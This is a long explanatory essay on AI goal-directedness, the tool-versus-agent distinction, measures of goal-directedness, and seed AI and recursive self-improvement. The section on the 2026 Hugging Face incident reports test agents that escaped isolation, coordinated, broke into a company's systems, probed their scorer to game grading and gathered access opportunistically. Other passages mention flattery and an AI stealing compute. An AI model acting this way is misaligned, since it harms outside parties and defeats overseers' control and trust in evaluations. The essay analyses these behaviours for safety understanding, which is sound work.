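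Chess engines differ in how clearly they represent the goal of winning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a program that searches through possible continuations with a neural network that proposes a move instantly. The searching program represents its goal fairly literally, because it contains a definition of checkmate and compares continuations. But it mostly compares them using substitutes for checkmate. Deep Blue, for example, counted pieces because it couldn't search to the end of the game, though pieces matter in chess only as a means of winning. The instant network might play just as well, but its moves alone wouldn't show whether anything inside it represents checkmate. Neither program tries to win by means outside the game, such as distracting its opponent when it is losing.

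A chatbot that correctly names the capital of Mongolia might have the goal of informing the user, pleasing the user or continuing the text in the most likely way, since the same answer serves all three. Asking it to judge a bad poem by the user would reveal more, because informing the user and pleasing the user would call for different answers. The chatbot may also have a lasting goal without remembering earlier conversations, since the same weights operate in every conversation. If training has left it with a tendency to flatter, it will tend to flatter every user.

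When an agent works for days, its goal may belong to the scaffold, the software that keeps the assignment in a file and repeatedly shows it to the model. Someone could test this by deleting the file or giving the agent a new job. An agent that then drops the old job had a goal only for as long as the job lasted, while one that quietly keeps working on it has something closer to a lasting goal.

### Why broad ability doesn't supply a goal

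In November 1999, Rob Harris complained to a mailing list that people misunderstood how developers build an AI. He argued that developers have to tell a system what to do, and that no system starts out doing everything and then gets restricted to one task. Yudkowsky agreed and called the mistake the "general motive" fallacy. He compared it to a "general reasoning" fallacy that, in his view, had for decades kept AI researchers from studying specialised kinds of thinking.

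Ability does not by itself give a machine aims. A machine that can translate poetry, remove an appendix and design a bridge has no reason to do any of them just because it can. However, Harris was describing systems whose builders specify the task. Engineers who train a language model don't write its behaviour line by line, so it may acquire aims that nobody chose.

The standard form of the broader claim is the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a person gets into a car to drive to work, drives to work to do a job, and does the job to earn money. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only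 final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

The case for the thesis rests on how knowledge and goals work together. Yudkowsky describes a mind that wants a wet sponge but believes that fire makes sponges wet, so it sets the sponge on fire. If it learns that water makes sponges wet, it will use water instead. The new fact changes its method but not its goal, and no further fact about sponges would make it want a dry one. Similarly, more intelligence would give the sand-counter better ways to count sand.

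The most serious objection is that this leaves too much out of intelligence. General intelligence surely includes the ability to think about one's own goals, and Goertzel and Pennachin include self-understanding in their description of AGI. People examine their goals and give some of them up. A man who has collected stamps for thirty years may decide that it was a waste of time. If some goals are more worth having than others, a superintelligent machine should be better than people at finding that out.

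Bostrom replies that he uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could be extraordinarily good at these and still be unreasonable in some richer sense. Understanding a moral truth also doesn't guarantee caring about it. A con artist can know how much his victims will suffer and still take their savings. The stamp collector could reject his hobby because he also cared about other things, such as his children, but a machine with a single final goal has nothing else to weigh it against.

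The reply works as a defence of what is possible, as long as "intelligence" keeps its narrow meaning throughout. But we can't infer from the thesis which goals are likely. A language model becomes broad by learning from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of human aims. Bengio and colleagues worry that a system trained to imitate people could pick up their self-preservation and moral flaws along with their skills. The method that made the system broad would then also have shaped its goals, even if another method could have produced the same breadth without those goals.

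### Tools and agents

If ability doesn't supply goals, perhaps people could build a very capable system that has none. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation that had published Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver choose another. It doesn't control the car, and it has no goal that misleading anyone would serve.

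Karnofsky distinguished a *tool* from an *agent*. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only explains what it found, including the likely side effects and the alternatives.

This works well for a driver who can see that the suggested route goes through a flooded village, but less well for a plan with four thousand steps that no human expert fully understands. If people approve whatever the tool recommends, its recommendations are carried out without any real human check.

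Yudkowsky claimed in 2001 that any real-world AI would have represented goals. He pointed out that an AI which always took the first option in alphabetical order would keep undoing its own work. This is a good argument about systems that take many actions, but a weaker one about systems that answer a question and stop, although a hard question can also require a long series of choices about what to look up and which idea to follow.

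The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2016) built on that last point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The title makes it sound like a matter of machine psychology, but the argument is mostly about economics, and it has two parts:

1. *Agents are cheaper and faster to use.* A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. A company whose software can act by itself will beat a competitor whose software waits until Monday morning.
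2. *Agents can become more capable.* An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about each problem. These are actions too, and a system that is good at choosing them will learn more from the same resources.

Companies have largely moved in the direction Gwern expected. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading companies were now focusing on general-purpose agents, and blamed profit, national security and competition between laboratories. But Gwern's argument is about what people will choose to build. If broad ability automatically produced agents, market pressure wouldn't be needed to explain why companies make them.

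Bengio and colleagues want to resist the pressure. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the range of things a system can do. A completely paralysed person may be highly intelligent and have goals, but has almost no affordances. Developers can therefore make an agent less dangerous by narrowing its knowledge, limiting its actions or shortening the period over which it can plan.

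The proposed *Scientist AI* would explain the world without trying to change it. One part, the world model, would generate theories to account for the data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. As with the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for separate AI services, the aim is to get the benefits of general ability without an all-purpose agent.

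Even a prediction can affect events. For example, an influential forecast that a candidate will lose may persuade her supporters to stay at home. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the Scientist AI what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. Its training would then give it no incentive to favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

The Scientist AI would also serve as a guardrail for agents. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a company's old records. The Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance of serious harm, the company has set the limit at 1%, and the software blocks the action. (The numbers are invented.) The agent would still have its goals, but a second system would have to approve its actions.

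Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to a Scientist AI could build an agent from it by repeatedly asking how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. An ordinary scaffold could run this loop, so they also call for security measures and laws. Their safety guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computing power, and any real version would be an approximation. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents still describes how people use a system, but it gives little assurance that a tool couldn't be made into an agent with a little programming.

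### Measuring goal-directedness

Tools would be easier to distinguish from agents if we could measure goal-directedness. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They asked how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by chance.

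Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose that it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about mice and cheese gives each direction a probability of 1/2. Someone who thinks the mouse wants cheese, but makes mistakes, gives the correct direction a higher probability. The measure compares the two predictions:

MEG = the average of ln P(action) − ln(1/n), using the best-fitting P

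MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", ln is the natural logarithm, and n is the number of available actions. P is the probability of the mouse's actual action under the goal hypothesis. To calculate P, MacDermott and colleagues make each action's probability proportional to e^(β × U), where U is how much the action is expected to achieve and β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. They then choose the β that best predicts the mouse's actions.

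With cheese worth +1 and no cheese worth −1, the best β is ln 2, about 0.69. The goal hypothesis then gives the correct direction a probability of 2 / (2 + 1/2), or 80%, which matches the mouse's behavior. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for chance, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69. One that always turns left scores 0, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help to predict its turns. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure detects any reliable connection with the cheese, including avoidance.

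MacDermott and colleagues also tested simulated agents in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row and wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. They replaced some of a good agent's moves with random ones. At 10% random moves it scored 2.4, at 50% it scored 0.20, and from 70% upwards it scored less than 0.01. (Longer tasks allow higher scores, so these can't be compared with the mouse's.)

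A second experiment made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it. An ideal agent scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square but only 16.8 when it was three squares long, because success in an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. With four squares the score rose slightly, to 18.9. When an algorithm searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so it looked as if it wanted only that part. A system that would accept many outcomes can therefore appear to have a much narrower goal than it does.

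The measure can also fail to distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, if a commuter can get to work only by being on the platform at 8:15, she will seem at least as determined to be on the platform as to get to work. We can't tell from her behaviour on ordinary mornings which she wants for its own sake.

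Everitt and colleagues were interested in a different problem, the difference between failing and not trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as the tendency to use available abilities and resources for a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

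A model scores 2/3 if it builds a tower 17 cm high when random choices would produce one of 15 cm and its abilities would allow 18 cm. This measure treats the mouse differently. If the mouse misses the cheese 20% of the time only because its nose is unreliable, it scores 1, because it is doing everything it can.

Everitt and colleagues gave eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic four tasks with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high:

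- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with typical errors of 10%. The models could measure as often as they liked.
- Given all the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- Actually build those two towers, with a 20% chance that any action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage of text.
- Build the two towers without knowing the heights in advance.

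Each model attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately, for instance by asking it only to find the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder who made errors of the same size but used every skill fully.

No model clearly achieved full goal-directedness in the two tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt at the hardest task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 11.32 cm for a block that could not have been taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but built the towers without doing so. In one attempt at the simplest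 task, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the best possible tower.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model fell well short of what it could do. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of each model. All eight models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

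A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in their instructions. Developers may also have trained the models to be brief and finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring after one attempt might be serving that aim well.

Both methods judge a system by its actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also examined a model's internal workings. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal one square at a time. They trained a *probe*, a small separate program, to reconstruct the map from the numbers passing through the model. Even on the largest grids, 15 by 15 squares, the probe's estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average.

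The probe also helped to separate mistakes from lack of effort. On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the blurred map the probe recovered. In those cases, the model may have been heading for the goal but relying on an inaccurate map.

But a probe can read information that the model isn't using. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal numbers to change where it represented the agent or the goal, changes to a single layer had no effect on its choices. To change those choices, they had to alter every layer at once, and only in certain places. They found good evidence that the model represents the goal, but didn't establish that this representation controls its moves.

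Arghal and colleagues also found signs of a goal nobody had assigned. In some mazes they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. They suspect the model had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress. If so, this is a small example of a habit carried over from training into a task where it serves no purpose.

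*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither kind of method can measure goal-directedness objectively, because both depend on assumptions about what counts as a goal. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of the point. Their score depends on which outcomes the investigator considers, and any system with fixed responses looks perfectly goal-directed if its "goal" is to do what it does. This rules out a single number for how goal-directed a system is, but narrower questions can still have definite answers. For example, investigators can determine whether the cheese helps predict what the mouse does, even though a person had to choose to ask about cheese.

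### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' actions and writing. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

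METR judged that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the *scorer*, the program that marked their work, graded solutions, rather than trying to steal the answers to their test. Some of the tasks were impossible to solve honestly because of a mistake in the test, and the agents expected the scorer to reject solutions they had obtained by cheating, so knowing how it worked would have been useful to them.

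Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, offered a broader explanation on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in September 2026. She said that the agents did many things for general, opportunistic reasons, such as improving their internet access because it might help the group later. These explanations can all be partly true, and most of what the agents did fits more than one of them. But they make different predictions:

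- Agents that wanted the answers should stop once they have them.
- Agents that wanted to understand the scorer should lose interest if someone explains it to them.
- Agents that wanted more access in general should keep looking for it even when they have the answers and the scoring rules.

Nobody can tell from the training objective what goal a model has learned. If engineers reward a model for passing tests, it might come to pursue high marks, finished tasks or whatever has usually led to either. The agents' behaviour was certainly goal-like, since so many of them worked towards a shared result. But MacDermott and colleagues' proof applies here too. If understanding the scorer was the only way to pass, agents that cared only about passing would have looked just as interested in the scorer as agents that cared about the scorer itself.

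METR had better evidence than behaviour alone because it could also read the agents' reasoning. But that reasoning is only a partial guide to what caused their actions. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should measure the blocks again and then didn't. An agent's stated reason for an attack could likewise be accurate, incomplete or unrelated to the actual cause.

The incident is weakest as evidence of a lasting goal. About 500 agents didn't join the attack, though some may have had no opportunity. The others were in an unusual situation, with impossible tasks and a way to contact one another. To find out whether they had a goal that would outlast the test, investigators would have to give the same models solvable tasks, explain the scoring and see whether they still tried to get out.

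Why the agents cheated affects what OpenAI should fix. If they cheated only to pass, fixing the impossible tasks removes much of their reason to cheat. If they tend to gather access whenever they can, they will do so again in the next test, even if every task in it is fair.

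## What counts as self-modification and self-improvement

An agent that keeps its assignment in a file can often edit the file and so change what it does next. A computer virus that scrambles its own code to get past a scanner also changes itself. Neither change makes the system better at improving itself. Most writers who warn about self-modifying AI have in mind a system that does get better at this, but they disagree about what kind of system could do it and what it would have to change.

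### Five accounts of seed AI

In Yudkowsky's 1999 account, a seed AI can rewrite both the source code it understands and its *architecture*, the plan of its main parts and how they work together. The AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or could build new infrastructure quickly with nanotechnology. He wrote that this required self-awareness, but only in the sense of having a model of itself.

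Rob Harris asked Yudkowsky how anyone would make a program "understand" anything, and Yudkowsky replied with a link to his design notes. The question was fair, because a program can rewrite its own code without understanding it. For example, a three-line script could replace every "colour" in its own source with "color".

By 2002 Yudkowsky was putting more weight on breadth. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, he expected a successful project to start with a primitive general intelligence, a "complete but imbecilic mind" whose parts all worked together, though badly. Whatever intelligence it had would then become a tool for building more. That leaves room for people, rather than the AI itself, to use the tool, at least at first.

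Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also treats architecture as what a seed AI improves. Architecture matters more than individual beliefs because it affects everything the system does. A system that learns when the local shop shuts gains one fact, but one that switches from checking a million records one by one to finding the right one in about twenty steps gets faster at every task that involves looking something up.

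LessWrong defines seed AI as an AGI that recursively rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". An earlier version of the entry was looser, describing it as an AGI that would act as the starting point for a recursively self-improving one. AISafety.info's definition requires only the programming skill to start a process that could end in superintelligence.

Whether a machine counts as a seed AI depends on the definition. Suppose a program can only write machine-learning software. Every month it produces a better version of itself, and an engineer clicks "approve" before the new version runs. It isn't a seed AI by LessWrong's definition, because it isn't general and a person takes part. It may well be one by AISafety.info's definition, and it would be one by Yudkowsky's 1999 description if it understands its own code.

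An AGI that could do the same work but has no access to its own code might still qualify under AISafety.info's definition, which depends on ability. It would not qualify under LessWrong's, which depends on what the system does, because it doesn't rewrite anything.

AISafety.info's definition also depends on how far self-improvement could go. Under this definition, a program that improved itself a hundred times and then reached a permanent limit would never have been a seed AI, though nobody could have known that at the start. Anyone who wants to test a system before running it would do better to measure its skill at AI programming and forecast separately how far it could improve itself.

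### Modification, improvement and recursive improvement

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorted programs that change themselves into three levels:

- *Modification* changes a program without making it better. Some viruses rewrite their own code so that security software won't recognise them, but the underlying method stays the same.
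- *Improvement* raises performance but leaves the basic method alone. A genetic algorithm, for instance, makes many slightly different solutions to a problem, scores them, keeps the best and varies those again. It might find an excellent delivery route, but the procedure for varying and scoring is still the one its programmer wrote.
- *Recursive improvement* makes a program better at improving itself. It can replace the original method with a completely different one, and do so more than once. Yampolskiy knew of no working program at this level in 2015.

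A change is an improvement only by some measure. Yampolskiy measured what the algorithm could do, but a virus writer could reasonably count avoiding detection as an improvement. Choosing a measure is harder for general systems. If an update makes a chatbot better at algebra and worse at Portuguese, whether it has improved depends on how much weight each skill is given. Yampolskiy suggested using IQ tests designed for machines, but the result would then depend on which questions were chosen.

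Repeated self-improvement isn't always recursive, as one of Yampolskiy's examples shows. Some compilers take a program's source code and produce a faster version of the program. An engineer can run such a compiler on its own source code, then repeat the process with the result. Yampolskiy guessed that the first round might make the compiler 20% faster and the second 3%, and that the gains would shrink to nothing after a few more rounds. The compiler gets faster at finding the same kinds of improvements, but it doesn't become able to find new kinds.

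Papers label these levels differently. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use the same three levels but call the middle one "Weak RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and they place virtually all current language models and agents there. Yampolskiy called that level weak self-improvement and kept the word "recursive" for the top one. A system described as recursive may therefore not be recursive in Yampolskiy's sense, just as a genetic algorithm is not.

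### What a system can change

Yampolskiy noticed that a recursive improver might replace most of its source code from one generation to the next, which makes it hard to say what the "self" in self-improvement is. He therefore suggested reading RSI as "recursive source-code improvement". On that reading, each system builds a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

People may call two systems "the same" because they share code and weights, because one running process connects them, or because they have the same job and goals. The answer depends on what has changed:

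- *Memory.* An agent writes down that a client hates phone calls and reads the note the next morning. Most people would call it the same system, just as someone who keeps a diary is the same person. But a note that says "ignore the old assignment" could change its behaviour more than a small adjustment to its weights.
- *Scaffold.* An agent rewrites its instructions, its tools or the software that runs the model. The model is the same, but the system as a whole is not quite. Zhang and colleagues count the Gödel Agent, an experimental program that rewrites its own scaffold, as only partly self-modifying, because it can't change the model it relies on.
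- *Weights.* If an agent retrains its own model, the new version may behave differently on any task, including tasks that had nothing to do with the retraining. It has the same name and perhaps the same job, but earlier test results may no longer apply to it.
- *Training method.* An agent that discovers a better way to train models hasn't changed at all. The benefit goes to the next model that somebody trains with the new method.
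- *Hardware.* The same program on a faster chip gives the same answers sooner. By most standards it is the same system.
- *A separate successor.* The old system can go on running beside the new one, so there are clearly two. At most they share a job and a set of goals.

Writers disagree about whether extra hardware counts as recursive improvement. Yampolskiy thought that designing a faster type of memory would count, but that buying more memory wouldn't, because it makes the system no better at improving itself. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) includes buying or stealing access to more computers among the ways an AI could reinvest its intelligence. Yampolskiy's exclusion seems too strict. If an AI improves itself by running experiments, twice as many computers may let it run twice as many experiments, which would make it better at improving itself.

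A program can rewrite itself completely without a clear moment at which one system ends and another begins. Zhang and colleagues point out that a running program can't safely overwrite the instruction it is executing with arbitrary code. In the workaround they describe, the program stores the new core as data, hands control to it, and then overwrites the old core, which is no longer in use. There is a complete, working program at every stage, but by the end the original core may be entirely gone.

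A machine that designs a better designer and then shuts down speeds up progress about as much as one that rewrites itself, but whether the result is the same system matters a great deal for safety checks. As Yampolskiy noted, a proof that a program is safe applies only to that particular code, so somebody has to redo it after every rewrite, although a small change may need less work than a new program.

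People also take part in most improvement today. Yampolskiy called improvement *indirect* when scientists and AI systems improve AI together, and *direct* when the system makes every change itself. He doubted that indirect improvement was self-improvement, because the scientists' own minds don't change. By his definition, AI companies that use their models to help develop new ones are improving AI indirectly, even if the models do most of the work.

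### Learning and self-modification

During training, a separate program adjusts the model's weights, and engineers decide when to run that program, so the model isn't modifying itself. If all learning counted as self-modification, the term would apply to nearly every modern AI system.

A phone keyboard does update itself, but always by the same rule. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) defines a learner's *policy* as everything about it that can change, and its learning algorithm as whatever does the changing. If the policy includes parts of the learning algorithm, the system can change how it changes itself. Schmidhuber called this a *self-modifying policy*. Similarly, a student learning Portuguese verbs changes how she learns when she notices that flashcards work better than lists and switches to them.

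A program that updates its weights, θ, using the training formula θ − η∇L(θ) is learning. An engineer could add a rule that also adjusts the step size, η, when progress slows, so that the program changes how it learns. But that rule is itself fixed. The engineer could add a second rule to adjust the first, and a third to adjust the second, but the top rule would always be fixed. A self-modifying policy avoids this problem because it has no separate top level. The program that acts on the world can also rewrite any part of itself.

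A self-modifying program needs some way to tell good changes from bad ones. Schmidhuber's earlier *success-story algorithm* reviewed the changes a program had made to itself at certain moments and undid those that hadn't led to faster rewards. Suppose a program earns 2 points an hour, makes one change and earns 3, then makes another and earns 2.5. The algorithm would keep the first change and undo the second. It measured the rate of reward over all the time since each change, so a change could also get credit for later improvements it had made possible.

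### How fast improvement can grow

Yampolskiy's definition of recursive self-improvement has two parts. The system gets better at improving itself, and its improvements become more substantial over time instead of running into diminishing returns. A small calculation shows why the two parts are worth separating.

Suppose a system starts with ability C = 1, and that each month it adds an improvement that depends on its present ability:

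new C = C + 0.1 × C^p

The numbers in this illustration don't describe any real system. The exponent p represents how strongly the system's ability affects the size of its next improvement. A system that is faster by the same factor at every level of ability has a multiplier larger than 0.1, but speed raises p only if it grows with ability.

| p | Ability after 10 months | Growth in the tenth month | Time to reach 1,000 |
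|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5% | about 830 years |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 7% | about 51 years |
| 1 | 2.6 | 10% | about 6 years |
| 2 | 6.1 | 43% | 15 months |

With p = 0, the system improves itself but not recursively. It adds 0.1 every month, however able it has become.

With p = 0.5, the improvement is recursive, because each version is better than the last at making improvements. The system adds 0.10 to its ability in the first month and 0.14 in the tenth. But ability grows faster than the improvements do, so the percentage growth keeps falling. Ability takes nine months to pass 2 and another twelve to pass 4, and it keeps growing without ever exploding. The improvements keep getting larger, as Yampolskiy requires, if we measure them in units of ability, but not if we measure them in percentages.

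With p = 1, growth stays at 10% a month, like compound interest. This matches the philosopher David Chalmers's *proportionality thesis*, which says that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yampolskiy reports that Chalmers used this assumption to argue that a chain of slightly better machines leads to superintelligence. But the rate matters as much as the exponent. At 0.1% a month, reaching 1,000 would take about 576 years.

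Only p = 2 looks like an explosion, though it is hard to distinguish from the others for the first few months. After three months, ability is 1.4 for p = 2 and 1.3 for the rest. For p = 2, it passes 16,000 in month 15 and 26 million in month 16.

The exponent combines two opposing effects. A more able system is a better researcher, but it has already made the easy improvements. If research skill grows in proportion to C, and the difficulty of each further improvement grows in proportion to the square root of C, then p = 0.5. If difficulty grows faster than skill, p is negative and each improvement is smaller than the last, as with the compiler.

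Yudkowsky treated the size of these returns as the central open question in 2013, and outlined three possible answers:

- In an *intelligence fizzle*, each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more work, so that w units of work yield only log(w). Starting from 1,000 units of work, with natural logarithms, the first gain is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the figure to 6.915, and reinvesting again makes no visible difference.
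- In an *intelligence combustion*, AI speeds up growth in roughly the way that new technology always has. Any single AI adds little compared with the billions of people in the world economy.
- In an *intelligence explosion*, an AI puts its gains into faster processors and better basic algorithms for its own thinking. Human inventors have never been able to do this with their brains.

His case for an explosion relied partly on evolution, which didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as the previous step had taken. This suggests that better brains didn't become drastically harder to produce. But this is evidence about natural selection acting on brains, and engineers working on software may run out of easy improvements earlier or later than evolution did.

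The formula also treats ability as one number, although a system could improve its memory, scaffold, weights and hardware separately. According to *Levels of AI self improvement*, an online draft, gains at each level shrink over time, but gains at different levels may multiply. Doubling performance at each of six levels would then make a system 64 times better, but only if the gains are independent. Doubling chip speed, for example, helps little if an agent spends most of its time waiting for laboratory results.

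### The Gödel machine

The most exact description of a self-improving system is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design in which a program rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. It works as follows:

1. *The designers state the goal.* They write a *utility function*, u, which gives a number to each possible situation. A typical choice is the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life.
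2. *They write down what they know.* The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, the cost of each computation and whatever the designers know about its surroundings.
3. *Two programs run side by side.* One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world. The other is a *proof searcher*.
4. *The searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof.* The proof has to show that u is higher if the machine makes the rewrite now than if it keeps its present program and goes on searching.
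5. *The machine rewrites itself.* It does so only when it has found such a proof. The new code can replace almost anything, including the problem solver, the axioms and the proof searcher.

A program can contain a full description of itself without an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. This sentence shows how: *Write this out twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this out twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows the instruction ends up with the whole sentence. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own source code.

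The comparison in step 4 counts continuing the search as part of keeping the present program. Suppose the machine expects 100 points with its present problem solver and finds a rewrite that would bring in 120 (these numbers are invented too). If the axioms imply that the search will soon turn up something worth 140, waiting may be worth more than 120. In that case, the machine can't prove that it should switch, provided its axioms are consistent. Schmidhuber therefore calls every switch "globally optimal", meaning that it is better than waiting for an alternative, given the utility function, axioms and searcher that the machine started with. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, the switch may still be a bad choice in practice.

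The proof must also account for every later rewrite that the current one would make possible. One proof therefore covers improvement, improvement of the improver and every level above, which solves the problem of the fixed rule at the top.

Schmidhuber's examples show how much of itself the machine could change. It might speed up part of its proof searcher. With a 100-year lifetime, it might spend the first 10 years building faster hardware. Assuming it received no reward during those years, this would increase its total reward if the new hardware raised its yearly reward by more than about 11% for the remaining 90. It could even replace its utility function, but only if the change scored higher under the old one.

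If pressing one button forever earned the highest reward, the machine might delete its proof searcher to press the button faster. This would be an improvement by the machine's own measure, but it would end all further self-improvement. So a system that is fully able to improve itself can have a goal that gives it a reason to stop.

This design has little practical use, mainly because the proofs are too hard to find. Schmidhuber's searcher tests programs that generate proofs, giving longer programs a smaller share of its time. If programs are built from ten possible instructions and the right one is twenty instructions long, it would get about one part in 10^20 of the searcher's time. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach that program's first step. The machine could speed up the searcher, but it would first have to use the slow searcher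 to find a proof justifying the change.

Another obstacle is that someone has to turn knowledge about customers, traffic or medicine into formal axioms accurate enough to support a proof. Schmidhuber is right that the axioms can include probabilities, so the machine doesn't need certainty about the world, but this doesn't remove the obstacle.

Some good rewrites also can't be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much in such cases either. This is hard to accept, because people often try a new method without proof and keep it if things go better. Schmidhuber's own success-story algorithm worked in much the same way.

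Later researchers have mostly taken that approach. Zhang and colleagues describe practical systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, that kept the name "Gödel" but replaced the proof with tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine judges changes by scores on outside benchmarks. Testing is possible on real computers, but a rewrite that does better on a hundred test tasks may still do worse on the next one.

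### The "introspection threshold"

Zhang and colleagues suspect that current language models lack something they need for sustained self-improvement. Their July 2026 preprint starts from an idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement, which a system needs *introspection* to cross. They use this term, without implying consciousness, for a system's ability to simulate its own workings and use the results to decide what to change.

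They reviewed earlier experiments on four abilities and rated current language models on each:

- *Modelling themselves: partial.* Models can often estimate whether they will answer a question correctly, but have a weaker grasp of their limits than of their purpose.
- *Predicting their own behaviour: weak.* The evidence conflicts. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. Song and colleagues tested 21 models and found no sign that they had special access to their own workings.
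- *Finding their own errors: unreliable.* When models reflect on an answer, they sometimes become more confident in a mistake.
- *Changing themselves: shallow.* Gains usually level off after a few rounds.

Zhang and colleagues call this "quasi-introspection" and conclude that the evidence doesn't show that any current model has crossed the threshold. They suggest three reasons. First, a model can't read its own weights, which are far larger than the text it can process at once. Second, it produces each word in a limited number of steps, so it can't run a full simulation of itself. Writing out its reasoning gives it more steps, but these work on text, not on the weights. Third, when a model writes that it is unsure, it may only be repeating how people write when they are unsure.

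The ratings are a plausible summary of what models can do by reflecting on themselves, but the threshold is a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues prove that a program needs a full description of itself to be able to direct any possible change to itself without outside help. Useful self-improvement may need much less. Engineers have improved language models for years without knowing what most of the weights do. An agent could do the same, without simulating itself, by training several copies of its model in different ways, testing them and keeping the best.

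Some of the evidence in the preprint supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who found that language models struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers often get worse when they try. This is a good reason to doubt self-improvement by reflection alone, but it provides little evidence about an agent that can run its new code and see whether it works.

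## Whether self-improvement requires general intelligence

An agent that rewrites its own software and tests the result has to be good at programming. It's less clear whether it has to be good at anything else. Some people expect any AGI to be able to improve itself, because AI research is one of the things humans can do. Others expect a program to be able to improve itself long before it can plan a holiday or write a decent letter.

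Both groups could be right. Every surgeon can tie a knot, but so can plenty of sailors.

### Can any AGI improve itself?

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, give the usual argument that it could:

1. Humans can program better AIs.
2. An AI at least as smart as humans in all respects could therefore program better AIs too.
3. Those AIs could program better ones still, and so on.

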